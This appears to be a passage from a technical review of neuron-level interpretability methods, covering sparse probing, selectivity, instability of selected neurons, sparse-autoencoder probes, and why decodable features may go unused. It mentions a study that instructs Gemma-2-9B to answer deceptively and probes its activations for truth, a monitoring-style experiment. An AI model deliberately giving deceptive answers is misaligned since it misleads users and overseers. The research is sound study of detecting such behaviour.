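The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when few neurons were used, but its own ranking was better when more were used. Antverg and Belinkov found this by testing every probe with every ranking, and the usual comparison would have missed it. They suggest that the greedy search behind the Gaussian ranking finds a few informative neurons well but increasingly misses the best combinations as the set grows, and that it also misses informative neurons whose activations do not follow a bell curve.

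Gurnee and colleagues avoid much of this confusion by training the same kind of probe after every selection, so differences in their table mainly reflect the choice of neurons. The score still only measures what a linear probe can decode. When Antverg and Belinkov changed activations instead of probing them, the difference-of-means ranking usually had the strongest effect in M-BERT, although it had usually done worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests.

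### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorising individual words, for example that "the" is a determiner, without detecting anything determiners have in common. A control task, which Antverg and Belinkov take from Hewitt and Liang (2019), measures how easily a probe can do this. The researcher gives each word type a fixed random label, so every "dog" might be 1 and every "house" 0. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can predict them only by memorising words.

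selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

Suppose one probe has 94 per cent accuracy on the real task and 84 per cent on the control task, while another has 90 and 60 per cent. The first is more accurate, but the second has a selectivity of 30 points rather than 10, so it gives better evidence that the activations represent the grammatical attribute.

Antverg and Belinkov found that, beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every combination and with every ranking. They conclude that the Gaussian probe was memorising words. Memorising helps explain why the Gaussian probe was more accurate than the linear probe with six of the seven rankings at ten neurons, and with five of the seven at 50 and at 150. This advantage was clearest for part of speech, where many examples are function words such as pronouns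 and determiners.

Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. A selective probe can still detect the wrong feature, because a control task with random labels does not remove correlations between real features. Very sparse probes can memorise little, so researchers should report selectivity for each k rather than once for the method.

### Neurons that carry the same signal

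Suppose neurons D and E are exact copies, and an L1-regularised probe needs a total weight of 2 on their shared signal. It can give D a weight of 2 and E a weight of 0, do the reverse, or give each a weight of 1. The prediction and the L1 penalty are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on details of the training algorithm. A penalty on squared weights would favour an equal split, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². But a probe limited to one neuron must leave out D or E, and nothing in the data favours either.

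Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause the same problem. Suppose neuron D misclassifies 40 of 1,000 examples and neuron E misclassifies 42, with 30 errors in common. A one-neuron probe selects D. If these error rates are typical, E will make fewer errors than D in about three out of ten new samples of 1,000. In those samples, the researcher would report E instead, although accuracy would hardly change.

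Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the selected neurons and repeating the search to find those that a sparse probe leaves out for this reason. There can be many of them. In their compound-word experiment, a few neurons usually stood out for each word, but the 50 best neurons in a layer all had high F1 scores.

Vaddi and Vaddi measured how much this kind of instability affects hallucination neurons. They trained each L1-regularised classifier with five random seeds and compared the sets of neurons with non-zero weights. Their measure was Jaccard similarity:

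J = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in at least one set)

Across 60 experiments, one for each combination of model, domain and prompting style, the mean overlap was 0.467. For two sets of 100 neurons, this is about 64 shared neurons out of 136 distinct ones (64/136 ≈ 0.47). Experiment averages ranged from 0.351 to 0.640, or about 52 to 78 shared neurons per 100.

Vaddi and Vaddi call this moderate agreement and conclude that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, not just a particular random seed. The overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 from a model with more than 300,000 neurons would rarely share even one. The incomplete overlap is also consistent with the claim that the classifiers predict wrong answers, because different sets of neurons can predict equally well. But every seed used the same questions and labels, so neurons that respond to a fault in the dataset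 could reappear just as reliably.

The result weakens claims about particular neurons. If a paper lists 100 hallucination neurons, changing the seed would replace about 36 of them. The result also makes lists from different domains or prompts harder to compare. Two runs on a single domain share only about 64 of 100 neurons, so if two domains share 50, that overlap should be compared with 64 rather than 100.

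The cause of the instability is less clear. An L1-regularised probe usually has a single best solution when the data and penalty are fixed, so a new seed should matter only if training stops early or several solutions are almost tied. A seed could also change the list of neurons by changing the training examples or the chosen penalty. Vaddi and Vaddi do not report which of these their seeds affected.

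### What an optimality proof guarantees

Gurnee and colleagues argue that optimal sparse probing addresses the problem that Antverg and Belinkov identified, because the search provably finds the best neurons. When the search finishes, this does rule out a poor search as the cause of a poor result. But the neurons are only proven to be the best for the given training data, candidate neurons, loss and penalty.

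An optimal search could correctly select neuron D on one sample and its near-copy E on another. It cannot recover a neuron that a filter removed beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues used difference of means to reduce a layer to 50 candidates. This left about 537 million possible sets of eight, far fewer than in the whole layer, but the search could consider only those 50 neurons.

They also stopped each search after 60 seconds, and many searches, especially for larger k, reached this limit without a completed proof of optimality. They often had to use a strong penalty on squared weights to speed up the search, and a set that is optimal under this penalty may not be optimal under a weaker one. The search also minimised a training loss, whereas the table reports F1 on new data. The L1 probe can therefore score 0.906 with eight neurons while the optimal method scores 0.902.

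### Layer, position, scaling and checkpoint

Some of the choices that affect the list come before the search. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures several of them in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 neurons. The method is a refined difference of means. For a Python construct such as the "for" loop, one set of generated prompts contains the loop, and a second contains the word "for" in another role, such as inside a comment. Each activation x is first converted to

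z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the neuron's mean and spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position. A neuron's score is its mean z on the first set minus its mean z on the second. The top 5 per cent, or 7,373 neurons, become the construct's "carriers".

Wilam generates the prompts twice, with the same basic structures but different names and surrounding code, to estimate how much of any difference is noise. For the "for" loop, the two resulting lists share 87.2 per cent of their neurons, compared with 5 per cent by chance. This overlap is the baseline for judging the other changes.

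The choice of scaling clearly affects which neurons are selected. Wilam normally calculates μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by token type and how far through the prompt the token appears. With coarser groupings, the lists share a median of 73 to 87 per cent of their neurons with the original lists, depending on the grouping. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs, the overlap is lower than changing only the prompts would produce.

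Token position and form can matter even more. The word "for" is one token at the start of an unindented line and a different token when the line is indented. The carriers of the same loop in these two settings overlap by only 49.4 per cent, whereas repeating the measurement in either setting gives an overlap of about 84 per cent. Researchers also make many smaller decisions about position. Gurnee and colleagues used only the surname when probing facts about people, because first names can reveal properties such as gender, and they ignored the first 50 tokens of source files to avoid standard text such as licences.

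The mix of examples also affects the scores. Wilam reweighted the prompts to change how often different names and surroundings appeared. The median change in a construct's scores across all neurons was 2.34 times the change from generating new prompts.

Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can be difficult because many layers may score almost perfectly. In Wilam's tests on one layer of trained checkpoints, linear probes had a median accuracy of at least 99.8 per cent, which leaves little room to compare layers or constructs. The layer with the largest response depends on which layers are included, and the peak moved for 41 per cent of constructs when Wilam excluded the final layer. Selecting the best layer on the test set also tends to overstate its score, because that layer came first partly by chance. Selecting it on a separate validation set avoids this.

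The effect of regularisation strength is less well documented. Vaddi and Vaddi tried five strengths, spanning a factor of 10,000, and kept the one with the best cross-validated AUROC. Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a small subset of models and features, then used them everywhere else. Neither study reports how the list of neurons changes with the strength, although the three-neuron example shows that the ranking can change.

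Training changes the readings too. Between the first two checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the median construct's scores moved 8.56 times as much as they did with new prompts. Later in training, 1,000 steps still moved them 3.56 times as much. The choice of units can reverse the apparent trend. From the first to the last checkpoint, the overall response grew for 144 of 169 constructs in standardised units but shrank for 148 in raw units, because the neurons' ordinary spread had shrunk.

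These measurements come from one small model and one programming language, and lists of 7,373 neurons may behave differently from lists of five. Wilam acknowledges that the two sets of prompts understate the noise because they share their basic structures, so the multiples above are probably too high. Repeatability is also limited evidence, because part of the agreement between prompt sets evidently does not depend on anything the model has learned. Scores from two sets of prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 in the trained model, where 1 would be a perfect match, but still reached about 0.71 in an untrained model with random weights.

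### What to report

To repeat a selection, another researcher needs more than the name of the method and an F1 score. A report should include:

- the exact model and checkpoint, the layers searched, and the point in the network where the activations were recorded;
- the dataset and its splits, the token positions, and any averaging over tokens;
- the scaling of activations, and any filter applied before the search, with the number of neurons it left;
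- the selection method, the loss, the type and strength of penalty, and how that strength was chosen;
- for an optimal method, the time limit and whether the proof finished;
- the final classifier and its held-out score for each k, alongside scores for random and reversed rankings and a control task;
- the layer, index and weight of every selected neuron;
- the overlap between lists from different seeds and, separately, from different samples of the data, with the overlap expected by chance;
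- the scores of the best neurons left out.

The share of runs in which each neuron appears is also useful to report, because the average overlap between lists does not show whether the same neurons recur. If lists of 100 neurons share 64 on average, the same 64 could appear in every run while the rest change, or every neuron could be replaceable by others from a larger pool. Only the first case would justify singling out those 64 neurons for further study.

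## Interpreting the selected neurons

Suppose no single neuron in a layer predicts a label well, but three or four together predict it almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues point out that superposition can produce these scores, but so can two other arrangements.

### Superposition, union and composition

Their example of superposition is the phrase "social security", which three polysemantic neurons detect together. Some unrelated inputs activate one of these neurons more strongly than the phrase does, but the sum of the three activations still identifies the phrase because the neurons have almost no other triggers in common.

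In a union, the labelled feature is broader than what any single neuron responds to. For example, a layer may have a separate neuron for each of several sports but none for athletes in general, so a probe for athletes needs all of the sport neurons.

In a composition, the labelled feature is the overlap of several independent features. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model that also has a soccer neuron can represent a living female soccer player by activating all three, so a dedicated neuron would add little. A probe for living female soccer players would do badly with one neuron and well with three, even if none of the three is polysemantic.

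A simplified example shows how similar the scores can be. Treat each neuron as a detector that makes a positive call whenever it fires, and suppose that:

- in the union, each of four sport neurons fires on a different quarter of the athletes and on nobody else;
- in the composition, the soccer neuron fires on every soccer player, and a quarter of the soccer players are living women;
- in the superposition, each of three neurons fires on "social security" and on three other equally common phrases, and none of those other phrases activates more than one neuron.

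| Case | Precision, best single neuron | Recall, best single neuron | F1, best single neuron | F1, all neurons together | Neurons that fire on a positive example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | One of four |
| Composition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | All three |
| Superposition | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | All three |

F1 alone cannot distinguish union, composition and superposition. Checking which neurons fire on the same example (co-activation) identifies a union, because each athlete activates only one sport neuron. It does not separate composition from superposition, because in both cases every positive example activates all three neurons.

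To separate those two, a researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron. The soccer neuron also fires on men who play soccer, whereas a "social security" neuron also fires on unrelated phrases. The researcher has to judge which triggers are related, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one calls a single feature.

The model's weights provide some evidence that does not depend on this judgement. In the earlier example of five features in two dimensions, reading a feature back meant subtracting an offset to cancel interference. A neuron can do this with a large negative bias, but it needs large input weights so that the right feature still activates it. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found that the early layers stood out in every model. They infer that roughly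 the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. This supports superposition as a general account of early layers, but it cannot show that a particular set of three neurons is an example of it.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Precision and recall provide information that F1 alone does not. A sport neuron has high precision but low recall as a detector of athletes because it responds to something narrower than the label. A neuron with low precision and high recall may respond to something broader.

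Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron in Pythia 6.9B that is broader than the feature they probed for and another that is narrower. When they probed for passive verbs, they found a neuron in layer 8 with high recall but low precision. It fires on every passive verb, but also on adjacent adpositions (words like "by") and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "written" in "a letter written in haste". When they probed for verbs in general, they found a neuron in layer 9 with high precision but low recall. It fires on most kinds of verb, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain grammatical roles. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and the researchers warn against assuming that a model divides language up as people do.

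Low precision can also be a sign of superposition. All the neurons in the compound-word experiment had higher recall than precision. Here the false positives are more informative than the precision score. The passive-verb neuron's false positives are grammatically related to passive verbs, while a compound-word neuron's are a mix of unrelated phrases.

The balance between precision and recall also depends on how the researcher sets up the probe. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall, and giving positive examples more weight in training usually does the opposite. A researcher should therefore check several thresholds before concluding that a neuron is broader or narrower than the label.

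### Looking beyond the strongest examples

The quickest way to interpret a neuron is to read the passages that activate it most strongly. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this can make a complicated neuron appear to have one simple meaning, an effect that Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) called an interpretability illusion.

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model shows how this happens. In a sample of 300 million tokens, it fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those 20 examples are only one in every 500 million tokens, so they reveal almost nothing about what the neuron usually does, but anyone who read only them would probably have concluded that it detects a fragment of German.

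Averaging a neuron's activation over every occurrence of each token in the vocabulary is a somewhat better check, because it also counts weaker activations. Gurnee and colleagues used these averages to discover that their apparent athlete neurons responded to whole sports. However, the average can hide the effect of context. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on "return" in the programming language Go and 0 on "return" elsewhere. If a tenth of all occurrences are in Go, its average is 0.5, the same as for a neuron with an activation of 0.5 on every "return". Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron that fires on "return" only in Go code by averaging separately for each programming language.

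A neuron's output weights provide a different kind of evidence. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which produces a score for every token that could come next. Ignoring normalisation, one unit of activation changes these scores directly by

W_U w_out

where w_out is the neuron's column of W_out. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this for neurons that always fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raise the scores of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower the scores of most lower-case tokens. Among the lower-case tokens, the largest increases are for words like "amazon" and "wordpress". This suggests that the neurons also help to write web addresses, where a full stop does not end a sentence.

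This calculation can reveal a role that isn't apparent from the inputs alone, but it covers only the direct path from the neuron to the output. A neuron in an early layer may affect the output mostly through later layers, and measuring that indirect effect requires an intervention.

### Probing sparse autoencoder latents

If neurons are hard to interpret because they mix features, one option is to probe a different unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector of activations x as a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from that list. In a simple version:

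f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of f). The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. Each coordinate of f is called a latent. Researchers hoped each latent would correspond to one feature, so that a probe could find the right latent without untangling polysemantic neurons.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on latents. The researchers expected an advantage when training data is scarce or flawed, because a probe limited to meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn noise. They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, repeating the main results on two other models. For each dataset, they ranked the latents by difference of class means and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128.

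The comparison was designed to measure what SAEs would add for someone who already had good alternatives. The researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They chose the best one on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added the SAE probes to the list of candidates and repeated the procedure. They did this under four kinds of difficulty:

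- data scarcity, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples;
- class imbalance, with positives making up between 5 and 95 per cent of the data;
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- distribution shift, with test data of a different kind from the training data.

SAE probes won on some individual datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the results under any of the four conditions.

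Results from an earlier round of the same project had been more favourable to SAE probes, which beat logistic regression on more than 40 per cent of datasets when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. The researchers later explained that the gains on noisy data depended on picking the best method by its test score. When they used validation data to choose, they could not reliably predict which method would win, and they concluded that the SAE probes had probably won by chance.

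Stronger baselines reduced other apparent advantages of SAE probes. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent when the researchers took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a passage, but the ordinary probes used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent against an ordinary probe that could also combine information across tokens.

Latents can mislead in the same ways as neurons. One latent detected the English phrase "control group" perfectly but did not fire on its Spanish, German or French translations, so it was narrower than the concept. In a dataset about whether a description suits a character, the most predictive latent seemed to fire on computer code.

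Some latents helped the researchers find faults in the data. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the best latent detected a full stop at the end of the text, which was more common in the AI examples. Ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same fault, but the researchers found it easier to spot with existing SAE tools. They now see such exploratory work as the best current reason to use SAEs.

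The experiments give good evidence that SAE probes are not generally better classifiers than ordinary probes. They give weaker evidence about whether latents are easier to interpret than neurons, because the ordinary probes could use the whole activation vector, and a probe that uses thousands of coordinates can classify well without identifying any meaningful unit.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a related objection in an online discussion of similar experiments on detecting harmful intent. Even a perfect SAE, he argued, might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones, so poor results do not show that the latents are wrong. A member of the team behind those experiments replied that a clear performance gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. Another participant offered a way to reconcile the two views: the model might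 represent something close to harmful intent but not identical to the benchmark's definition. A latent could then describe the model accurately and still score below a probe trained to fit the benchmark.

### The case for single neurons

SAEs are less necessary if neurons are already easy to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that most are, though he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He had previously helped establish the opposite view, partly through a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers often cited this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

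Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He describes a general pattern, which he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training that are related to those it already has. One language neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

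Cammarata blames the apparent disorder in InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak interpretability tools. When he and others first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data.

His evidence on language models is more preliminary. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles separately makes the results look cleaner than counting neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one in each direction, counts as two poles with one job each.

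Cammarata also revisited GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he could interpret 1.7 per cent of them in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. The sampling error on the new figure is about 4 percentage points either way.

More seriously, the two figures may not measure the same thing. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron and scored how well it accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. A neuron could fail this test because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, even if a better one existed. The blogger thezvi likewise warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90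 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked on both the 2023 sparse-probing study and the SAE comparison, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the definition matters. The connection between its triggers is understandable and may explain how the neuron developed, but it doesn't give a simple rule for when the neuron fires, so a researcher labeling text for it would have to list each trigger.

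A better test would be to write down an explanation and use it to predict the neuron's activation on new examples chosen at random. For the InceptionV1 neuron, "V shapes" should predict activations better than "cats or cars", including on images without animals or vehicles. Without a test like this, people can easily find a connection between almost any two triggers after seeing them.

Arora and colleagues found that small sets of neurons could account for a model's behaviour about as well as small sets of SAE latents, which provides some independent support for studying neurons directly. But a small set of neurons is not necessarily interpretable. Cammarata's hypothesis also does not rule out the polysemantic neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers. Neuron 111 belongs to a model with 70 million parameters, whereas the Qwen model has 32 billion.

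Even if Cammarata is right, a probe can give a neuron the wrong label. A probe for cats might select the V-shape neuron, which would then look polysemantic because it also fires on cars. The neuron would have a single meaning, V shapes, that differs from the cat label used to test it.

Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can fully explain a model. Hindustan Times reports his example of this composition problem, a neuron for pointed objects that plays a part in a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 16,384 neurons in each layer, so even a correct label for every neuron in one layer would leave about 134 million pairs to consider.

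## Why a decodable feature may go unused

A feature is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Even a neuron that responds to exactly the labelled feature may have no effect on the model's output.

### A model with two neurons

Suppose a model has two neurons, and each input either has a feature (z = 1) or lacks it (z = 0). Both neurons copy the feature, but the output y depends only on the first:

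a₁ = z

a₂ = z

y = 1 × a₁ + 0 × a₂

A probe on the second neuron predicts z perfectly. But on an input that has the feature, setting a₂ to 0 leaves y at 1, while setting a₁ to 0 changes y to 0. Even with more data or a better search, the probe cannot distinguish the two neurons, because they have the same activation on every input and it has no access to the weights 1 and 0.

The second neuron even predicts the model's output perfectly. If half of all inputs have the feature, then:

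- among inputs where a₂ is 1, y is 1 in 100 per cent of cases;
- if we set a₂ to 1 on every input, y is 1 in 50 per cent of cases.

If we observe that a₂ is 1, we can infer that the input has the feature and that a₁ is also 1. We can't infer either if we set a₂ to 1 ourselves, because doing so doesn't change the input or a₁. A probe measures only what we can infer from observed activations, so to find out what a neuron does, we have to set its activation and see what changes.

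Few neurons in a real model have output weights of exactly zero. An unused neuron is more likely to write to the residual stream in a direction that has no effect on how later layers compute the output in question. The same neuron might matter for a different output. For example, a neuron that responds to French could be irrelevant to verb endings but help the model choose the right quotation marks. So a claim that a model uses a neuron should specify which output the neuron affects.

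Probing can also fail to detect a feature that the neurons encode. Suppose the feature is the exclusive-or of two neurons, so it is present when exactly one of them is active. If all four combinations of active and inactive are equally common, each neuron is active on half of the inputs with the feature and half of those without it, so a probe on either neuron alone does no better than guessing. A linear probe on both reaches at most 75 per cent accuracy, because no straight line separates the two classes.

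A later MLP layer can still compute the feature exactly:

z = a₁ + a₂ − 2 × ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

If the output depends on z, switching either neuron on or off always changes the output. Yet each neuron's difference of class means and mutual information with the label are zero, so a search that scores neurons one at a time would rank both last.

### Early evidence

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether models represent properties that their training task does not need. They built training sets in which every example had the same value of a property, such as the tense of the verb, so the property could not help with the task. They then probed the trained models for that property on other sentences. Probes did about equally well whether or not the task needed the property. This held even when the word vectors were trained from scratch, so the information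 did not have to come from pretrained vectors. The study probed representations of whole sentences rather than neurons, but it shows that a model can learn a feature that its task does not need.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from a trained model's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then deleted the direction that the probe used:

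h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The new vector h′ is the representation h with its component along w, the vector of the probe's weights, removed, so that probe can no longer detect the property. A new probe might find the property in another direction, so the procedure was repeated many times. The results showed that properties that were easy to decode were not necessarily important for predicting words.

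### Rankings for prediction and for control

Antverg and Belinkov examined individual neurons, which these early experiments had not done, although their "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector. They ranked them using the three methods compared earlier: linear probe weights, the greedy Gaussian search and the difference of class means, the last of which had usually done worst in probing.

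To test the same rankings by intervention, they tried to change one grammatical attribute of a word while keeping the word itself. For example, an intervention on tense should turn "makes" into "made", but not into "make" or "prepared". They shifted each selected neuron towards its average for the other value of the attribute:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the new value − mean for the old value)

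The multiplier α was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and shrank towards 0 further down the ranking. The measure was how often the model then predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute. This rate rose as more neurons were changed, then levelled off. The table shows the rate where it levelled off for singular and plural in Spanish in M-BERT, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

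| Layer | Linear probe weights | Gaussian search | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 (110) | 0.19 (100) | 0.35 (60) |
| 7 | 0.26 (50) | 0.20 (40) | 0.25 (30) |
| 12 | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |

In layer 12, the simplest ranking had the largest effect with the fewest neurons. It had the highest rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer in M-BERT, and the linear ranking had the highest rate in the other five. The Gaussian ranking never had the highest rate, although it had been the best for probing with small sets of neurons.

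The advantage was smaller in XLM-R, the other multilingual model, where the difference of means did best in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties. In three monolingual models, the difference of means again did best in most cases.

The comparison also favours the difference of means for a reason that has little to do with whether the model uses the neurons. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and this ranking selects the neurons where that difference is largest. At the top of the ranking, a neuron with a difference of 1 moves by 8, while one with a difference of 0.1 moves by only 0.8. Some of the larger effect of neurons chosen by difference of means may therefore come from the size of the change.

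When Antverg and Belinkov changed 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, the model got 49 per cent of words wrong. This included 37 per cent where it produced the right word with the wrong gender. The other 12 per cent were different mistakes, so the neurons probably also carry information about other properties. Setting the same neurons to zero had almost no effect, so the result depends heavily on the type of intervention.

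The experiments show that a ranking's probing score poorly predicts how well the ranking will control the output. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the neurons with the largest differences of means more than it uses the others.

### The same information in several places

A transformer can represent the same information at several layers and tokens but use it at only some of them. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task where they knew exactly what the model had to work out. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])".

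To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues looked for this variable and two others, depth (the number of brackets currently open) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs). They studied directions in the residual stream and attention links between tokens, rather than neurons.

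All three variables were decodable to some extent. In the main model, a probe identified the top of the stack with 100 per cent accuracy. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance.

Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart. In harder versions of the task, accuracy fell by 96.7 percentage points when they stopped the second layer from attending to the top of the stack, but by only 1.4 points when they blocked a random attention link. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in these versions. In the main model, removing the two most important dimensions for distance also had no effect, while removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average.

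Sharma and colleagues conclude that the models use the top of the stack but not depth or distance. Depth is the more convincing example of an unused feature, because distance was barely decodable. The distance probe made larger errors than always guessing the average would have.

Another of their experiments suggests that the models may use some of this information. Attention compares two vectors, a query and a key, to decide which tokens to read from. When the researchers removed 8 to 32 of the model's 64 dimensions from the queries and keys, using the directions found by the probes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, depending on how many they removed. They do not report a comparison with removing random dimensions, so some of this drop may be general damage. Still, the result is a good reason not to say that the models don't use these directions anywhere.

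Timing may explain the difference. The probes read the residual stream after the final layer, when attention has found the opening bracket. Information used in that search might remain there even though the model no longer uses it. The model clearly depends on the top of the stack, which was perfectly decodable from the residual stream, but removing it there had a much smaller effect than blocking the attention link.

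Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. The model makes its final prediction from an extra token, called CLS, which collects information from the whole image. They trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did with 100 per cent accuracy on test images. Their unit of analysis was the full activation vector of one token at one layer.

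Researchers used patching, which copies an activation from one input into the model while it processes another. In one experiment, they copied the activation of object A from an image of two objects, A and B, into a version of the image without B. Although A is in both images, copying its activation in the middle layers changed the model's answer from one to two. Copying it in the early layers had no effect. By the middle layers, the token for A had evidently taken in some information about the rest of the image.

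Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single token. The table compares the two methods.

| Token | Layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Object | Final | Above 90% accuracy | None |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% accuracy | None |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% accuracy | Changes the answer |

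The object tokens in the final layers resemble the second neuron in the two-neuron model, because they contain the count but the model no longer reads it from them. This is certain after the last layer, since a standard vision transformer predicts from the CLS token alone. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest probe accuracy would therefore look for the count in object tokens at a point where they no longer affect the prediction.

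The middle-layer object tokens show the opposite mismatch, but the probe's task was harder than patching's. The probe had to choose among ten possible counts, while patching only had to change the answer from one to two. A token could contain a rough signal for "more than one object", which would be enough to change the answer but not to predict the exact count. Huang and Chang's other examples fit this explanation. When they removed two of three objects and patched in the remaining object's activation, the answer rose from one to two but never reached three.

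Patching a whole token changes everything the token represents, so it cannot show which information caused the effect. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained model and found the same general pattern throughout. They call their account of how the count moves between tokens preliminary.

### Moving the probe without moving the output

An intervention can change what a probe predicts without changing what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

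They examined SAE latents at layer 20. If each latent has an activation f and adds a fixed direction d to the reconstruction, a linear probe with weights w has a score of approximately

f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + fₙ(w·dₙ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 latents by the size of w·d, which measures how closely a latent's direction matches the probe's. They also ranked them by a gradient-based estimate of how much a small change in each latent would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only about 12 per cent of the top latents appeared in both rankings, though chance would give an overlap of less than 1 per cent for the top 100.

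They then removed the contributions of different sets of latents and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and random sets about 1 per cent. In a separate comparison, every set contained 16 latents:

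| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by match with the probe and by activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match with the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the latents closest to the probe's direction shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing those high on both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. It also removed more of the activation vector's length, 13.9 per cent compared with 5.7 per cent, so the smaller effect on answers was not due to a smaller change to the activations.

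However, the first row shows that a probe can help to find latents that the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues selected these latents by how much each contributed to the probe's score, taking into account how strongly it was active. They did not use the model's answers to select them, yet these latents had the largest effect of any set in the table. Removing the probe's whole direction had a similar effect, changing 18.1 per cent of answers. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring use from a probe's weights alone, but it does not show that what the probe found was irrelevant.

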